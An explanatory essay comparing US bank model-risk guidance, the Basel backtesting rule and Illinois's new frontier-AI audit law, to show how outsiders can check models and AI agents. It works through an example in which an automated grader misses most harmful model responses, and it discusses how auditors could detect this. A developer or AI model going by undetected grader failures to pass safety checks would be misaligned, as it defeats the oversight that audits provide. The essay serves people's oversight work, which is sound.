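Banks also buy models, for instance to predict which borrowers will default, and US regulators have published advice on checking them since the 1990s. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies that supervise American banks, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), issued new guidance known as SR 26-2. This guidance replaces SR 11-7, issued in 2011, according to the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

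### Checking a model without seeing inside it

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that the principles of model risk management "remain applicable" even though a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret. Under the guidance, a bank should understand the model's design, the data behind it and how well it performs. It should also keep monitoring the model and compare its output with actual outcomes. If the bank customises the model, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes.

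Most of this is possible without the vendor's code. Imagine that a bank buys a credit score with a secret formula. The score predicts that 2% of the bank's 5,000 borrowers, or 100 people, will default within a year, and 140 do. If borrowers defaulted independently of each other, chance would rarely push the number above about 120, so the score is probably too optimistic. (A recession could have the same effect, because it makes many borrowers default at once.)

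The bank could raise every predicted rate by 40%. Bankers call this an overlay, and the agencies note that comparing predictions with outcomes can support one. But if 60 of the defaults came from 1,000 self-employed borrowers, and the other 4,000 borrowers defaulted as often as predicted, the bank should triple the rate for the self-employed from 2% to 6% and leave the rest alone. A 40% increase for everyone would make the predicted rate too high for four borrowers in five and still too low for the self-employed.

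The US banking agencies wrote in their model risk management guidance that secrecy makes validation harder, but that validating vendors' products is still an important part of managing the risk. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, goes slightly further and takes the vendor section to cover models that a bank is unable to validate.

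US bank regulators ask less of vendors than they did in 2011. SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, told banks to require evidence from the vendor about a product's design and intended use, and to expect test results and a clear account of the model's limitations. The new guidance only describes what "sound practice" includes for the bank. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists streamlined expectations for validating vendor models among the main changes. This probably weakens a bank's position in negotiations, since it can no longer tell a reluctant vendor that regulators expect it to get those documents.

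The agencies kept the idea of effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about changes where necessary. These experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get those changes made. If an analyst finds the error for self-employed borrowers but can't persuade the lending department to correct it, the analysis doesn't amount to effective challenge.

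A bank that urgently needs a model can also use it before validation is finished, as long as the bank considers controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This is similar to the airline limiting its AI agent to a small share of conversations and capping refunds.

### Guidance without enforcement

SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly. A bank would therefore not be criticized just for skipping the comparison with outcomes, but it could face action if its unchecked models led to unsafe lending.

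There is a reasonable case for keeping the guidance advisory. Banks vary a lot, and a bank that treats advice as a checklist may spend as much effort on a trivial model as on an important one. In 2025 the OCC had to explain that its guidance didn't require community banks to validate their models every year. The agencies now propose to replace their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers, and say banks often read it as a set of rules and applied heavy oversight to every supplier, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. The disadvantage of advisory guidance is that nobody outside a bank can assume it has done the checks. Solvency II, by contrast, requires insurers to show that they understand a model they buy.

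The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a machine-learning credit score, but not a chatbot or a language model that grades the chatbot's conversations. A spreadsheet that corrects the grader's failure rate seems to be excluded too, because the agencies don't count simple arithmetic as a model. For excluded tools, they advise banks to rely on their existing risk management practices.

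The OCC wrote in its April bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as a plan on 12 June, as did CRA (2026), a consultancy, on 9 July. The agencies don't seem to have issued it since. The FDIC published a separate request, which asks how the agency should examine banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

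The OCC partly filled the gap on its own in November 2026 with a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that the framework covers generative and agentic AI, which the OCC now calls "super intelligence", but creates no new requirements. Examiners may consider how much harm a system could do, whether its actions are reversible and how much it does without human approval. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that they may also consider whether the system comes from a third party. A system's sophistication matters less than these factors. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

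According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if updates, new prompts or a third party's modifications change its behaviour. The OCC also identifies a risk that a vendor's system will gain capabilities without the bank noticing.

Contracts can help with both problems. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) suggests writing an AI agent's permissions in terms that people can test. For example, a customer service agent might be allowed to answer questions about accounts but not to issue refunds. A bank can test that limit directly, unlike a promise that the agent is "safe". Steptoe recommends checking whether the vendor must give notice of material changes. Both firms sell advice on such matters, but notice is clearly useful because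 a bank can't retest an update it doesn't know about.

### The Basel traffic-light test

A bank that finds errors in a model has to decide how much less to rely on it. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, has a fixed rule for models of a bank's own trading losses. Here the bank supplies the model, and its supervisor is the third party that has to decide whether to trust it.

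Each day, the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. The bank counts how often its losses were larger than the forecast over the last 250 days. A correct model would average 2.5 such misses. The number of misses sets a multiplier, which the bank applies to its own measure of how much it could lose in stressed markets. These are the multipliers in the Committee's current standards:

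| Misses in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

(The original version, from 1996, ran from 3 to 4 and used a different measure of losses.)

If the bank's measure is $100 million, it needs $150 million of capital for this part of its risk while it stays in the green zone. With seven misses it needs $183 million, a $33 million penalty for an unreliable model. If a trading desk has more than 12 misses in a year, supervisors stop relying on its own model completely, and the desk has to calculate capital with a standard formula.

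The test often puts models in the wrong zone. A correct model has about an 11% chance of five or more misses, which would put it in the amber zone by chance. A model that misses twice as often as it should has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The test also doesn't account for the size of each miss, so a loss $1 million above the forecast has the same effect as one $500 million above it.

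The rule still lets everyone know the consequences in advance. An airline could put a similar rule in its contract with the supplier of its AI agent. If the supplier claims that at most 1% of conversations fail, the airline could have staff read 250 random conversations a month and stop the agent from issuing refunds if five or more have failed. The chances of error would be the same as the bank's. With 1,000 conversations and a threshold of 15 or more failures, the airline would wrongly restrict an agent that fails 1% of the time in about 8% of months, and would leave one that fails 2% of the time unrestricted in about 10%.

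The rule depends on frequent outcomes. A bank gets one every trading day and an airline could collect thousands, but an insurer would have to wait centuries to count misses on its estimate of a 1-in-200-year hurricane loss.

### What Illinois asks of an auditor

Illinois's governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that will require the largest AI developers to hire auditors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state safety law for large AI developers, after California's and New York's, and the first to require an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also calls the audits a first for the US.

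According to DLA Piper (2026), a large developer must retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on safety frameworks from 1 January 2028. A framework is the developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill that the Senate passed, gives more detailed terms, though the final law may differ on some of them. It covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. An auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each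 other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's results.

The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. It must also disclose its method and the kind of information it reviewed. It doesn't have to run its own tests of the models or check that the developer's tests work. The developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. If the developer promises to run a particular test and does so, an auditor could find it compliant even if the test is poor.

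For example, a developer might promise to run 1,000 harmful requests and add safeguards if the model complies with more than 1% of them. Its grader flags five responses, or 0.5%, so the developer adds no safeguards and appears to have kept its promise. But if the grader detects only a third of harmful responses, the model actually complied with 15 requests, or 1.5%, and the developer should have added safeguards. An auditor who accepted the grader's results would miss this. If the auditor instead had experts read a random sample of 300 of the 995 unflagged responses, the sample would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of the ten harmful responses the grader missed.

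The bill gives auditors some basis to look further. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance could reasonably ask whether a developer's tests support what it has said about its models. However, the ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably cover many honest mistakes about a weak test. Auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. If those come to include rechecking a sample of the developer's results, the audits could become much more informative without a change in the law.

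The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part, so readers should be able to tell whether the developer tested the model alone.

A California bill, AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. Another California bill, SB 813, would let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injury or damage. The certifier's own testing would be important under SB 813, because a certificate based only on the developer's results could protect the developer in court even if its tests were flawed.

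### What each kind of access can support

An auditor who has seen only published reports can't draw the same conclusions as one who has read the test records. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels for audits of leading AI developers. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

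The table is a simpler guide, based on the kinds of access that outside testers had in the cases above.

| Auditor's access | Claims it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | The developer's figures are consistent with each other | Whether the tests took place as described |
| The released model, through ordinary use | How this version behaves in the auditor's own tests | What it could do without its safeguards |
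| Test questions, transcripts and the grader's instructions | Whether the scores follow from the attempts, and how often the grader is wrong | Behaviour that the tests didn't try to bring out |
| An unreleased model, without safeguards and with its reasoning visible | Some of what a skilled attacker could get from it | How often it misbehaves in real use |
| Internal records and conversations from real use | Whether forecasts came true and the developer followed its own rules | Harm that nobody noticed or recorded |

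More access doesn't always lead to a stronger conclusion. Apollo Research had early access to OpenAI's Astra but couldn't draw a firm conclusion, partly because it had only three days. An auditor with ordinary access and three months could have learned more about some questions.

The Illinois bill gives auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This could cover test transcripts and internal records, but the bill doesn't mention access to the model itself. Developers may make auditors work on site and forbid them to copy material or take notes. An auditor can read 300 transcripts under those conditions, but would struggle to have outside experts label them or to run the same test elsewhere.

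Under Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538*, giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it. A developer can therefore share an unreleased model with an evaluator before it has to publish a transparency report, so the law doesn't discourage early testing.

### Who pays, who owns the tool and who publishes

Illinois bans making an auditor's fee depend on the audit's result, which removes the crudest conflict of interest. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again the next year. Few companies are large enough to need one of these audits, so an audit firm with four of them as clients might get a quarter of its income from each and have a strong reason not to upset any of them. Florida avoids this problem with hurricane models by having a state commission send its own review team to the vendor.

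The Senate's bill also doesn't address who owns the tools an auditor uses. OpenAI reportedly bought Promptfoo, which makes software that tests AI systems for weaknesses. An auditor with no financial link to OpenAI could still depend on a tool OpenAI owns if it used Promptfoo to test an OpenAI model. The purchase wouldn't make earlier results wrong, but OpenAI would from then on control which attacks to add and which faults to fix first. An auditor could protect itself by keeping an old copy of the software and running both versions on several companies' models. If an update improved only OpenAI's results, the auditor would need to find out why. Anthropic, by contrast, gave its tool Petri to Meridian Labs.

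Under the Senate's bill, the developer must also publish the results, posting a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with the law, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask for the report, but they also get a redacted copy. Readers can compare the developer's summary with the auditor's own words, unless the important passages have been removed. The bill gives the auditor no right to publish anything itself, and the developer may impose confidentiality terms that could prevent the auditor from pointing out a misleading summary.

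An Illinois audit would only partly meet the bank agencies' definition of effective challenge. The auditor should have the expertise and some independence, but it can only make recommendations and can't stop a release. A developer may also release several models between annual audits. Publishing the reports gives the auditor some influence, particularly if customers or insurers act on them.

### The case for using the developer's tools

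Auditors can still have good reason to use developers' tools. A developer often has data that no outsider can match, such as the private conversations behind OpenAI's forecasts. Developers also know how their systems work, and an outsider without that knowledge can easily test a model with the wrong settings or a broken script.

A developer can run its existing tests on each new version for a small fraction of the cost of the laboratory trial of novices.

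Independence doesn't guarantee quality, as the broken tasks in Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro showed. The bank agencies similarly write that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk management, and they accept that a model's developers may do much of the testing.

These are good reasons to use a developer's tool, but they don't justify accepting its results unchecked. The developer chooses the tests, decides which to report and gains from a good score.

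An auditor can keep most of the advantages of the developer's tool and still control the parts where a conflict of interest does the most harm. It could get every test result before choosing which ones to recheck, so that the developer can't clean up the sample in advance. Its own experts could label that sample without seeing the grader's verdicts. It could also ask for a version of the model with a planted fault and see whether the developer's tests find it. At five minutes each, reading the 300 responses in the earlier example would take 25 hours. A company with revenue above $500 million could easily afford that, even if biologists had to do the reading.
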